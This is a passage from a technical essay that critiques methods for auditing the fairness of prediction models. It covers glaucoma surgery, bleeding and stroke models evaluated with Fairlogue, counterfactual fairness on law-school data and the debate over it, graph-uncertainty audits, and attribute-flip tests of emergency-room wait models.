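The demonstration model predicts whether someone will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. Its data come from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research program that prioritizes recruiting people usually left out of medical research. The model adapts earlier work with the same program, which Physician's Weekly summarizes. Researchers in that earlier work used the records of 1,231 adults to check a model from a single medical center, then trained new ones. According to Souligne and Subbian, the single-center model had failed to generalize to the more varied population.

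Their own version is a logistic regression with 56 predictors, such as vital signs and other illnesses. The cohort has 3,880 people, of whom 726 (18.7%) had surgery. The model's AUROC is 0.709 and its accuracy is 65%. The first component gave these results on the test data:

| Group | People | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 238 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| White men | 247 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
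| Black women | 170 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Black men | 130 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The model missed 55% of the white men who went on to have surgery, compared with 22% of the white women. The gap in true positive rates is 8 points when patients are compared by race alone and 17 points when they are compared by sex alone. The comparison by sex also hides the fact that, among Black patients, the model did slightly better for men than for women.

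Souligne and Subbian then ran the third component, with 200 reshuffles of the group labels and a tolerance of 0.10. Each u-value is the share of reshuffles whose unfairness is lower than the observed unfairness by more than the tolerance. All the u-values were close to zero. Souligne and Subbian concluded that, among patients with the same covariates, the model was equally likely to be right in every group. In the abstract, they describe the disparities as "consistent with chance rather than systematic dependence on group membership".

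### Whether the gap is noise

A rough calculation suggests that chance is a poor explanation. If surgery was equally common in every group, the test data contained about 45 surgery patients among the white women and 46 among the white men. The standard error of the difference between their true positive rates is then

√(0.78 × 0.22/45 + 0.45 × 0.55/46) ≈ 0.10

The gap of 0.33 is more than three times that. It is the largest of six gaps, which makes an extreme value more likely, but the p-value is still below 1% after multiplying it by six to correct for this.

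The paper's other figures cast some doubt on the number 45. The test data are supposed to be a fifth of the cohort, which would be 776 people, but the table by sex lists 835. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, the rates above would imply a largest gap in flagging rates of 14 points. The paper reports 20, which would fit test data in which about half the records belonged to surgery patients. Souligne and Subbian mention "minority upsampling", which means adding copies or synthetic versions of the rarer cases to the data. Some of these may have ended up in the test data. If so, the published figures don't show how many different patients each rate is based on. But the gap would fall within two standard errors only if each of the two white groups had about 15 surgery patients or fewer.

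A larger dataset would make such comparisons more reliable. *The impact of race ethnicity and sex on fairness* (2025) uses one with 39,090 patients to examine how these attributes affect models that predict glaucoma surgery.

### How a large gap becomes a small one

Souligne and Subbian describe the third component's estimator in words. It takes group membership as the hypothetical intervention and derives error rates from "model-imputed probabilities over the observed covariate distribution". The most natural formula for this is

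imputed false negative rate of group g = Σᵢ (1 − Ŷᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ, g) / Σᵢ μ̂(Xᵢ, g)

Here μ̂(Xᵢ, g) is an outcome model's estimate of the chance that patient i would have surgery as a member of group g, and Ŷᵢ is 1 if the risk model flagged the patient. The sums include every patient, not just those in group g. Fairlogue calls the results cFPR and cFNR, but they don't involve Y⁰, so "imputed error rates" is a safer name.

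If surgery hardly depends on group once the covariates are known, μ̂(Xᵢ, g) is nearly the same for every g. The right-hand side is then also nearly the same for every group, so the imputed rates are almost equal even if the observed rates are far apart. This leaves little difference for the later reshuffling to test. If the summary of the imputed gaps is below 0.10, the u-value must be zero.

Two invented examples show what can be lost without a treatment variable. In both, each group has 100 patients, and the risk model flags every patient with high eye pressure and nobody else.

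In the first example, 40% of high-pressure patients and 10% of normal-pressure patients in each group have surgery. Group A has 70 high-pressure patients and Group B has 20. The model correctly identifies 28 of the 31 surgery patients in Group A but only 8 of the 16 in Group B.

In the second example, half of each group has high pressure, but the risks differ between the groups. In Group A they are still 40% for high-pressure patients and 10% for normal-pressure patients. In Group B they are 22% and 28%, perhaps because doctors there operate for other reasons. The model catches 20 of 25 surgery patients in Group A and 11 of 25 in Group B. The outcome model doesn't capture the difference in risks and assigns the Group A risks to both groups.

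| | Group A, observed | Group B, observed | Group A, imputed | Group B, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, different mix | 90% | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| True positive rate, different risk | 80% | 44% | 80% | 80% |

In the first example, the formula in effect adjusts for case mix. That may be reasonable, but the evaluator should know it has happened. The second result is wrong because the imputed rates hide the risk model's errors for Group B. They replace the actual outcomes of Group B's patients with an inaccurate model's predictions. If the imputed probabilities come from the risk model under evaluation, the check is also circular.

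The description of the estimator could also describe a regression estimator in Wastvedt and colleagues' supplement, which also imputes outcomes but averages only over a group's own members. Without its treatment variable, that estimator would preserve the gap in the first example but still lose the one in the second. Fairlogue's code is public, so users can check which version it runs before relying on the result.

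Fairlogue also offers a doubly robust version of the third component, which adds a correction that gives more weight to patients whose covariates are unusual for their group. In the second example, this correction would restore Group B's true positive rate to 44%, provided the weights were right. It would not change the result in the first example, where the imputed risks were correct. Souligne and Subbian used the version without the correction for the glaucoma model. That version depends entirely on an outcome model, unlike the main method of Wastvedt and colleagues.

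Souligne and Subbian suggest running both versions and say that a large disagreement between the results may mean that group and outcome are independent. It may also mean that the outcome model is wrong about one of the groups, which would be important for an auditor to know.

### The paper's own warning

Souligne and Subbian acknowledge much of this problem. They warn that when group membership and outcome are only weakly related, u-values drift toward zero, which reflects "model insensitivity to identity as opposed to actual fairness". They therefore advise against taking low values in such cases as definitive evidence of fairness, and recommend reading them alongside the observed gaps. They also caution against treating u-values as causal effects, since no one can normally change group membership.

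I would go further than the paper and say that a weak relationship between group and outcome is no evidence that a model's errors fall evenly. In the second example, 25% of each group has surgery, so group and outcome are unrelated, yet the model identifies 80% of the surgery patients in one group and 44% in the other. A weak relationship means only that an imputed error rate may not be able to detect such a gap. For the glaucoma model, the observed rates are much better evidence than the imputed ones, and they suggest that the model does badly at finding white men who will have surgery.

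### What reshuffling labels can test

It was probably the imputation, and not the reshuffling, that made the glaucoma gap vanish. With about 45 surgery patients in each white group and fewer in the Black groups, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of around 17 points in true positive rates. The observed gap of 33 would exceed the reshuffled one by more than 10 points in roughly four reshuffles out of five. A u-value calculated directly from the observed misses would thus be about 0.8 for the largest gap. (This again assumes that surgery was equally common in every group.)

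Used in that way, reshuffling is a useful test of whether errors are associated with group more strongly than chance would explain, but it can't show why. Reshuffling the labels of all patients breaks the link between group and everything else in the records, including eye pressure. In a large enough sample, the 40-point gap in the first example would be clearly larger than the gaps produced by reshuffling, even though patients with the same eye pressure have the same risk and receive the same prediction.

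To test a claim about patients with the same covariates, the evaluator would have to reshuffle group labels only among such patients. In the first example, the evaluator would swap labels among the high-pressure patients and, separately, among the normal-pressure ones. Each group would keep its mix of high- and normal-pressure patients, so the reshuffled gaps would cluster around 40 points and the observed gap would no longer be unusual. In the second example, the same procedure would still detect the difference in risk. With 56 predictors, however, hardly any two patients match, so the evaluator needs a model of how group depends on the covariates, as in case-mix adjustment.

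Neither procedure tests whether the model's predictions depend on race or sex, because each patient's prediction stays the same. A model that added ten points to every woman's risk could produce the same predictions on a given dataset as a model that never received patients' sex, and reshuffling would then give the same results for both.

### Bleeding and stroke

The toolkit's later results have the same difficulty. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, applied the toolkit to two more prediction tasks from All of Us.

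The first concerned bleeding within 90 days among 12,850 people taking SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. Only 5.2% had a bleed. The u-values for false positives were zero, but the models flagged so few people that every group's false positive rate was close to zero, so a gap of more than 10 points was hardly possible. For false negatives, the u-values for the average gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, and most of those for the maximum gap were higher. These results show that the toolkit doesn't always return zero. But none of the u-values for the average gap is below 0.05, so none is evidence that the unfairness is within the tolerance. Souligne and Subbian nevertheless conclude that most of the disparities were comparable to what random group membership would produce.

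The second task was to predict stroke within two years among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Across four groups by race and sex, the largest observed gaps were 9.4 points in true positive rates and 10.3 points in false positive rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, u-values near zero were almost guaranteed, with or without imputation. The paper interprets them as a sign that the disparities probably come from other covariates and not from direct discrimination by the model. The u-values can't support that conclusion, because the procedure never changes the model's inputs.

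How the developers set the thresholds may matter more here than any counterfactual analysis. The stroke model in that paper used a separate threshold for each group. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) trained the same type of model on the same cohort without fairness adjustments, and that model had an equalized odds gap of 36 points. FairSelect is a toolkit for choosing among ways to make a model fairer. It compares them only by observed gaps, so developers who use it will not see a counterfactual metric. The researchers applied many adjustments to the stroke models one at a time, and only 22% of the runs reduced the equalized odds gap.

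### Treatments that nobody coded

Oddly, all three test cases involve treatments. Many people with atrial fibrillation take anticoagulants, which prevent strokes, so a correct flag can be recorded as a false positive. Investigations at the child-welfare hotline can have the same effect. Souligne and colleagues say the stroke dataset contains medication codes, so an evaluator could at least try to estimate what each group's error rates would be if no one took anticoagulants. This would be difficult, because doctors may prescribe them to nearly everyone at high risk, leaving few untreated patients for comparison.

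The obstacle in the bleeding study is different, because everyone in the cohort had taken an SSRI. To learn what happens without one, an evaluator would need records of similar patients who took another kind of antidepressant or none.

Eye drops can lower eye pressure and delay glaucoma surgery. Surgery is also a decision, so the outcome records who had an operation rather than who needed one. Some of the Black patients whom the model "wrongly" flagged may have needed surgery but not received it. A high false positive rate would then partly measure poor access to care. Neither the observed nor the imputed rates can separate poor access from the model's errors, because both rely on the same record of who had surgery.

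An evaluator who can identify a treatment should use Fairlogue's second component, but should check one thing first. The paper prints the counterfactual false positive rate as

E[Ŷ(1 − Y)(1 − T)] / E[(1 − Y)(1 − T)]

where T is 1 for treated patients. Wastvedt and colleagues' formula divides each untreated patient's contribution by 1 − π̂, the estimated chance of going untreated, and the printed version omits this. What remains is the false positive rate among untreated patients. The omission is harmless if everyone in a group is equally likely to receive treatment, because the weights then cancel. They don't cancel when staff treat the patients whom the model flags, as they usually will if they are using the model. That is how the false positive rate at the hospital with home visits came out at 11% instead of 20%.

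The paper's formula for false negatives is incomplete in another way, because it uses Y⁰, which the records don't contain for treated patients. Both problems may be slips in the write-up. Souligne and Subbian call their code a faithful translation, and mention elsewhere that the original uses inverse probability weighting. Wastvedt and colleagues published a sample dataset with their R code, so a user can run both programs on it and compare the error rates. The glaucoma results came from the third component, so they don't depend on whether the error rates agree.

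### When there is no decision to change

In pure diagnosis, there may be no treatment to account for. If a model predicts from a scan whether a patient has a tumor today, the tumor is present or absent before anyone acts on the prediction, so Y⁰ equals Y and the counterfactual error rates equal the observed ones. The evaluator can compare the groups' observed error rates without imputing outcomes, adjusting for case mix if the groups differ in age or disease severity.

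This works only if the evaluator knows everyone's true condition, and hospitals rarely biopsy people whose scans look clear. Suppose a hospital biopsies every flagged patient in two groups and finds 40 tumors in each. It also biopsies a random tenth of the unflagged patients in the first group and finds one tumor, and a random half of those in the second group and finds five. Among patients with biopsies, the model seems to have missed 2% of the tumors in the first group (1 of 41) and 11% in the second (5 of 45). But each unflagged patient with a biopsy represents ten unflagged patients in the first group and two in the second, so the model missed about 20% of the tumors in both groups (10 of 50).

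The counterfactual question here is what the results would have been if everyone had had a biopsy. The weights and assumptions are the same kind as for the hotline, so the corrected rates will be wrong if doctors choose whom to biopsy based on symptoms they don't record.

None of this shows whether a patient's race or sex affected the diagnosis. To find that out, an evaluator has to change what the model receives and run it again.

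## Law-school grades: predicting for the same person with another race

Suppose a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and admission-test scores, without using race. As in the earlier college example, switching an applicant's race can't change the prediction unless the evaluator also recomputes the scores that race may have affected.

*Counterfactual Fairness* set out this calculation in 2017, with law-school grades as its main example. Kusner and his co-authors call a prediction Ŷ fair to a person with covariates x and protected attribute a if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

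P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the attribute counterfactual, the prediction after the evaluator sets the attribute to a′ and recomputes everything the attribute influences. Both sides refer to the same person, because both condition on that person's actual covariates and attribute. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a model that predicts the same grade for everyone is counterfactually fair.

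### One applicant, worked by hand

The calculation needs a structural causal model. In this invented one, A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, and each U stands for everything else that affects the result:

test score = 160 − 6A + U₁

college grades = 3.4 − 0.2A + U₂

The school predicts first-year grades as 0.02 × test score + 0.5 × college grades − 2. For a Black applicant with a test score of 158 and college grades of 3.3, the prediction is 2.81.

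1. Infer the background factors. The equations give Black applicants an average score of 154 and average grades of 3.2. This applicant is above both, with U₁ = 4 and U₂ = 0.1.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U₁ and U₂ alone.
3. Recompute the consequences. The test score becomes 160 + 4 = 164 and the college grades become 3.4 + 0.1 = 3.5.

The prediction rises to 3.03, so the model is unfair to this applicant by 0.22 grade points, even though it never received race.

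A model can make the same prediction under either race by using the background factors instead of the scores. For this applicant, the formula 2.85 + 0.02U₁ + 0.5U₂ gives 2.98 either way. But the school needs to know the applicant's race to work out U₁ or U₂, so removing race from the data would make this kind of fairness harder to achieve.

Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both color and race fixes this, because the race term cancels the part of the color preference that comes from race. This correction fails if race also affects the outcome. For example, if discrimination lowers some students' grades,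 a regression that includes race will predict lower grades for them.

### The law-school data

The real data come from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had influenced test scores, college grades and first-year grades, so they could not use any of the recorded covariates directly. Instead, they built two models that use background factors. "Fair K" assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, also influences all three results, and it predicts from an estimate of that knowledge. "Fair Add" works like the hand calculation. It predicts the test score and college grades from race and sex, then uses only the part left over.

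They tested these models on a fifth of the students and compared them with two ordinary models. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of a prediction error, with large errors counting for more.

| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Test score, college grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Test score and college grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What race and sex leave unexplained in the test score and college grades | 0.918 |
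| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair models' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. It is hard to tell how much useful information the fair models kept, because the comparison leaves out a model that predicts the average grade for everyone, which would also be fair.

The errors are also measured against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so some of the lost accuracy may only be a lost ability to predict the bias. Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that a counterfactually fair model can be the most accurate one on unbiased data. Their proof covers certain cases in which race and the outcome are linked only because of how people came to be in the dataset. It would not apply if discrimination lowers some students' grades.

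Kusner and colleagues checked the two ordinary models for fairness by assuming their fitted knowledge model was true and using it to simulate students, both with their actual race and with another. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, but the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted equations gave sex little influence on test scores or college grades. Such a test can only find unfairness that the assumed equations contain. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such equations generally cannot be disproved, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

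### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this causal modeling achieves little more than demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of race. A counterfactually fair model predicts from background factors that are assumed to be independent of race, so its predictions are too. They also argue that any model satisfying demographic parity can be used to build a counterfactually fair one. Its output is treated as the estimated background factor, and a second model repeats that estimate as its prediction. Because the estimate is held fixed when race changes, the second model is counterfactually fair.

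Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the basic case, where the model uses only background factors that are independent of race. He rejects the claim that parity implies counterfactual fairness, because a number labelled a background factor may not be one, and an evaluator can't use the label to work out what score an applicant would have had with another race.

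In a numerical version of his counterexample, a school rates each applicant by how many standard deviations their score is above or below the average for their own race. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the ratings have the same distribution in both, which is demographic parity. (One of Rosenblatt and Witter's own benchmark methods is a rescaled version of this rating.) For an applicant rated +1, the rating under another race depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that each person would have under the two races.

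| ρ | Average rating under the other race | Standard deviation around that average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rating is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Nobody has both scores, so no dataset can reveal ρ, and Silva points out that experiments can't either. The hand calculation used the same U₁ for both races, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

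Fairness doesn't always imply parity either. A fair model's predictions can differ between racial groups if it uses a covariate that is correlated with race but not caused by it, such as the wealth of an applicant's grandparents. Versions of the criterion that allow race to affect predictions through some causal paths have no simple link to parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments on the law-school data, in which two simple parity methods beat three methods taken from the counterfactual literature. Silva objects that one of the three, which Rosenblatt and Witter call "Level 1", merely drops race and sex from the inputs. The original Level 1 also drops every covariate that race or sex influences. This objection does not affect Rosenblatt and Witter's observation that the counterfactual methods often changed the order of students within the same racial group. A student who had been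 ahead of a classmate of the same race would then fall behind, which would be hard to explain to that student.

Silva is right about the logic. In the basic case, an evaluator can therefore treat a gap in average predictions as evidence that a model is not counterfactually fair, but can't treat the absence of a gap as evidence that it is.

Anthis and Veitch identify situations in which an observed metric can replace the counterfactual one. They assume that race and the outcome are associated only through a flaw in the data, and that no causal effects cancel exactly.

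| Flaw in the data | Example | Metric equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured outcome | Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether the person commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection by outcome | The data include only patients who had lab work, which is more likely for sick people and for wealthy people | Equalized odds |
| Selection by covariates | The data include only a bank's own customers, whose finances and group both influenced their choice of bank | Calibration |

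These metrics usually conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The same model could therefore be counterfactually fair under one account of how the data arose and unfair under another.

### When fairness requires a lottery

If ρ is less than 1, a school that wants to make counterfactually fair decisions may have very few options. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for a college that observes only race and a test score. Suppose the highest admission rate for any combination of race and score is 90%, and that it goes to white applicants with high scores. Had these applicants been Black, some would have scored high and others low. Fairness requires that the admission rate for those Black applicants also average 90%. Since no rate is above 90%, the college must admit 90% of Black applicants with high scores and 90% of those with low scores. The same argument in reverse shows that it must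 also admit 90% of white applicants at every score, so everyone has the same chance of admission whatever their score.

The proof assumes that a change of race could turn any score into any other. If the college also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could favor some ages over others but still could not use the scores. The proof does not apply if a change of race shifts every score by the same amount, as in the hand calculation. The college could then admit white applicants at 164 and Black applicants at 158. Fair Add assumes this kind of uniform shift, but Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways.

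Their more general theorem covers a large class of people with a stake in admissions. In the college example, each of them values an admitted applicant at

probability of graduating if admitted + λ (if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group)

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if some other policy, with no more places, is better in the eyes of all these people. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

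This is because a good policy must have a cutoff within each group. If the college rejects one applicant and admits another of the same race who is less likely to graduate, swapping them produces more graduates without changing the mix of races. The fairness condition and the number of places together determine the cutoffs. But the condition also imposes other requirements, which those cutoffs would meet only by coincidence. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to the sense in which a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly a half. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was the lottery.

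A defender of counterfactual fairness can object that the formula takes each applicant's chance of graduating as given. If discrimination lowers that chance for some students, ranking applicants by it carries the discrimination into admissions. Kusner and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect prediction of loan default is unfair by their definition if race causes default, for instance because prejudiced employers keep some people out of work.

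This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about lost graduates. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about diversity, because the better policies also admit more students from the group the criterion was meant to protect.

### The people missing from the data

The law-school survey covers only people who went to college, took the test, applied and got in. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this selection can make the counterfactuals wrong even if the equations would be right for the whole population.

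They give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. As a numerical illustration, suppose that people's scores would be spread evenly from 140 to 180 without the disability, that the disability lowers a score by 10 points, and that only people who score at least 150 apply. Applicants without the disability then score from 150 to 180 and average 165, while those with it score from 150 to 170 and average 160. An evaluator who sees only applicants will conclude that the disability lowers scores by 5 points. For an applicant with the disability who scored 155, the three-step calculation therefore gives a score of 160 without it, but the correct score is 165.

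The applicants with the disability were an exceptional group, because they had met the same standard despite a disadvantage. The calculation treats them as ordinary and corrects for only half of that disadvantage.

The assumption of exchangeability, which Fawkes and colleagues call ignorability, fails here. The attribute takes the place of the treatment, and there are no covariates to adjust for. For sex, exchangeability means that if the men in the data had been born female, they would on average have had the same covariates as the women in the data. A randomized trial guarantees exchangeability for a treatment. Sex at birth is close to random, so the assumption is plausible for sex in a whole population, but not among law-school applicants if society discourages some women from considering law. Fawkes and colleagues don't accept the assumption for race even at birth, because race is correlated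 with parents' education, income and neighborhood.

An evaluator can rely on the assumption for sex if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise, the effects of selection would have to cancel exactly. Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test that can disprove the assumption but not confirm it. They apply it to Adult, a dataset of US census records widely used in fairness research. If women with some combination of covariates have more than about a 48% chance of being in the data, no model with independent background factors can produce the correct counterfactuals for sex. Adult includes every census respondent who meets certain rules, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women who meet these rules therefore have a 100% chance of being included, so the assumption fails.

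For the law-school data, the threshold is 75%. The argument against the assumption is that people with better grades and scores are more likely to apply.

A model that is counterfactually fair according to such faulty equations still satisfies demographic parity in the data, and Fawkes and colleagues argue that this is all it achieves. Silva cites their result to support his own position, as a case where parity holds and counterfactual fairness does not. Both readings are correct, but Silva's is of little help to an evaluator who has only the selected data.

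### Whether it is still the same person

We have assumed so far that "the same applicant, but white" describes a specific person. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whose risk a court is assessing. A white Bob might have been born to white parents, or his actual parents might have had white parents themselves. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighborhood or somewhere else. Anthis and Veitch don't try to say which version is right.

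Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think the problem is more basic than vagueness. A structural causal model requires modularity, which means the analyst must be able to change one equation without changing the others. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of men and 35% of women. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The standard causal diagram has an arrow from sex to department and another from department to admission, as if sex were a bodily trait with separate social effects.

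Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Expectations about which subjects suit women might be an example. If an analyst removes all these effects and keeps only the bodily trait, the analyst has also removed what makes sex discrimination wrong. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social group, and use those to debate fairness.

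Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the main theories of race. If races don't exist, as skeptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, as social constructivists hold, an analyst can't detach it from a person and substitute another. The calculation best fits the theory that race is a biological trait, which they regard as scientifically outdated. They don't reject counterfactuals altogether, but they ask evaluators to state which concept of race they are using and why.

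The original paper by Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. It describes a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Changing the name on a job application, for example, alters perceived race. Silva is blunter, calling the opposing argument a "zombie" and arguing that race can have many components without this showing that none of them can be a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what they perceive as race, so the evaluator still needs a theory of race.

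Limiting the question to perceived race also defeats most of the purpose of the law-school calculation, because an admissions officer's perception can't change a test score the applicant already has. Fawkes and colleagues point out that if the change happens at the moment of application, the evaluator should switch the attribute and leave the scores unchanged.

US law doesn't settle the matter. Anthis and Veitch note that courts often reason counterfactually, as in the "but-for" test of *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), under which sex is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the employment statute also covers cases where sex was one motivating factor among several, so a causal effect at best describes only part of what the law prohibits.

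Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) defend a smaller claim in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*. They argue that a person has suffered discrimination only if their chance of the same treatment would have been different had they belonged to another group. But a difference does not prove unfairness. In their example, Simon, who isn't Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails a language test for a job that requires Spanish. He would probably have passed had he been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, but an employer who needs a Spanish speaker has done nothing wrong. On this view, an attribute counterfactual that shows no difference can rule out discrimination by a model, provided the causal model is right, but a difference is only a reason to investigate further.

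Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, instead hold each person's race fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for that person to get another result. They imagine an employer who hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. A rejected minority applicant would have needed better qualifications to get the job, while a majority applicant would get it with any qualifications. Comparing the qualifications each group needs exposes the discrimination without changing anyone's race.

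The evaluator must decide which characteristics count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues tested four models on 5,000 law students, including one that predicted at random and one that met Kusner's criterion. When test scores counted as part of opportunity, all four failed. The random model failed because test scores differ by race, and no prediction rule, however fair, can change that. Failure therefore doesn't show by itself that a model is at fault. The method avoids the objection about changing race, but it still needs a causal model of how scores arise, and the equations for that model are unknown.

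### Auditing over many causal graphs

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, and evaluators rarely know the correct one. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness* used a single graph for each of its models. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, published in January 2026, repeats the audit over many graphs and reports how much the results vary.

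The evaluator starts with known restrictions on what can influence what, for example that a person's convictions can't influence his or her age. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit these restrictions and the data. It runs on many resampled versions of the data, because small changes in the data can produce a different graph. For each graph, the evaluator fits linear equations, performs the three-step calculation for everyone in the test data and counts how many yes-or-no predictions switch.

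In a simulation with an attribute and two covariates, X₁ and X₂, these were the results for a logistic regression that did not receive the attribute:

| Restriction on the graph | Negative predictions that became positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before both covariates | 57.9% | 50% to 67% |
| The attribute doesn't directly cause X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59% |
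| The attribute doesn't directly cause X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

The researchers had drawn the attribute at random, so the restriction that placed it before both covariates was correct. That restriction led to a finding of serious unfairness. Ruling out one arrow led to the opposite finding, with a similarly narrow interval. The interval shows only how much the answer varies among graphs that satisfy the restriction, so an evaluator who chooses a wrong restriction can be confident in a wrong answer.

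The researchers then trained three kinds of model on Florida court records to predict reoffending, without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before criminal history in the graph. When they changed defendants' race from white to Black, 27% to 42% of the predictions of no reoffending switched, depending on the model. When they changed it from Black to white, 28% to 39% of the predictions of reoffending switched. For one model, the lower and upper bounds on the first percentage were both 28.8%.

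Such precision is hard to believe. The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection into the data, but these records cover only people the police had arrested. If officers are quicker to arrest people of one race, the Black and white defendants differ in ways that the graphs leave out. Earlier work by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues instead kept one graph and varied the strength of hidden influences, but an evaluator would need to vary both.

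The researchers also audited models that predict income from the Adult data. With no restrictions, they found no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, race, age and native country to come first, they found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women. Fawkes and colleagues had already shown that models of this type can't produce the correct counterfactuals for sex on the Adult data. The income models may well be unfair to women, but the narrow intervals don't include the error that selection introduces, because every graph in the audit leaves selection out.

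## Emergency-room waits and medical images: flipping one attribute

Recomputing the effects of a change of race, as in the law-school example, requires causal equations that hospitals seldom have. Many applied studies instead change the recorded sex, race or insurance status, leave every other column unchanged and run the model again.

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, with a model that predicts long waits in an emergency department. The data cover 173,856 adult visits to one urban trauma center from 2019 to 2021, all by patients whom triage staff placed in the middle of a five-level urgency scale. They counted a wait as long if at least 30 minutes passed between triage and entry to an examination room, which happened in 48% of visits. The model combines many decision trees, and its inputs include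 sex, race, insurance, language, chronic illness, vital signs, how the patient arrived and how crowded the department was.

| Group | Visits with a long wait | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44% | 26% | 24% |
| Women | 53% | 33% | 18% |
| White | 44% | 25% | 24% |
| Black | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Hispanic | 54% | 38% | 15% |
| Insured | 46% | 26% | 23% |
| Uninsured | 52% | 35% | 17% |

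The model missed fewer of the long waits among women, Hispanic patients and uninsured patients, but it also raised more false alarms for them, and its accuracy was 74% or 75% in every group. Wang and colleagues conclude from the fewer missed waits that the model worked better for these patients. However, fewer misses and more false alarms are the usual pattern in a higher-risk group, and these patients did have long waits more often.

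Two of the study's summary measures can hide such gaps. Its "equalized odds difference" adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Its "equalized odds ratio" divides one gap by the other, so a model with both rates 20 points higher for one group would score 1, the ideal value.

### After the flip

The researchers then edited the patients' records one attribute at a time, relabeling women as male, Black and Hispanic patients as white, and uninsured patients as insured.

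| Records changed | Accuracy | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Women to men | 75% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Black to white | 75% | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| Hispanic to white | 75% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Uninsured to insured | 75% | 72% | 29% | 21% |

Wang and colleagues write that the flips improved the false negative rates, but the table shows almost no change. They don't say whether each row covers only the changed records or every visit in the test data. The precision figures suggest that it covers every visit. Women had long waits in 53% of their visits, so error rates of 29% and 21% among women alone would imply a precision of about 75%, not the 72% in the table.

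If so, allowing for rounding, changing women's records raised the overall false negative rate by at most 1 point. Women account for 56% of the long waits, so their rate rose by less than 2 points. The gap between women and men is 6 points, so most of it doesn't come from the model's use of the sex column. The same calculation for Hispanic and white patients gives a rise of less than 3 points, compared with a gap of 9.

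The table can't show how many predictions depend on the changed column, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose flipping recorded sex changes the predictions for 20 of 100 women. Among those who had long waits, five are newly flagged and five are no longer flagged, and the same happens among those who didn't. Every error rate stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness, which concerns each person's prediction, so they should have reported the share of predictions that changed.

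### The same information in another column

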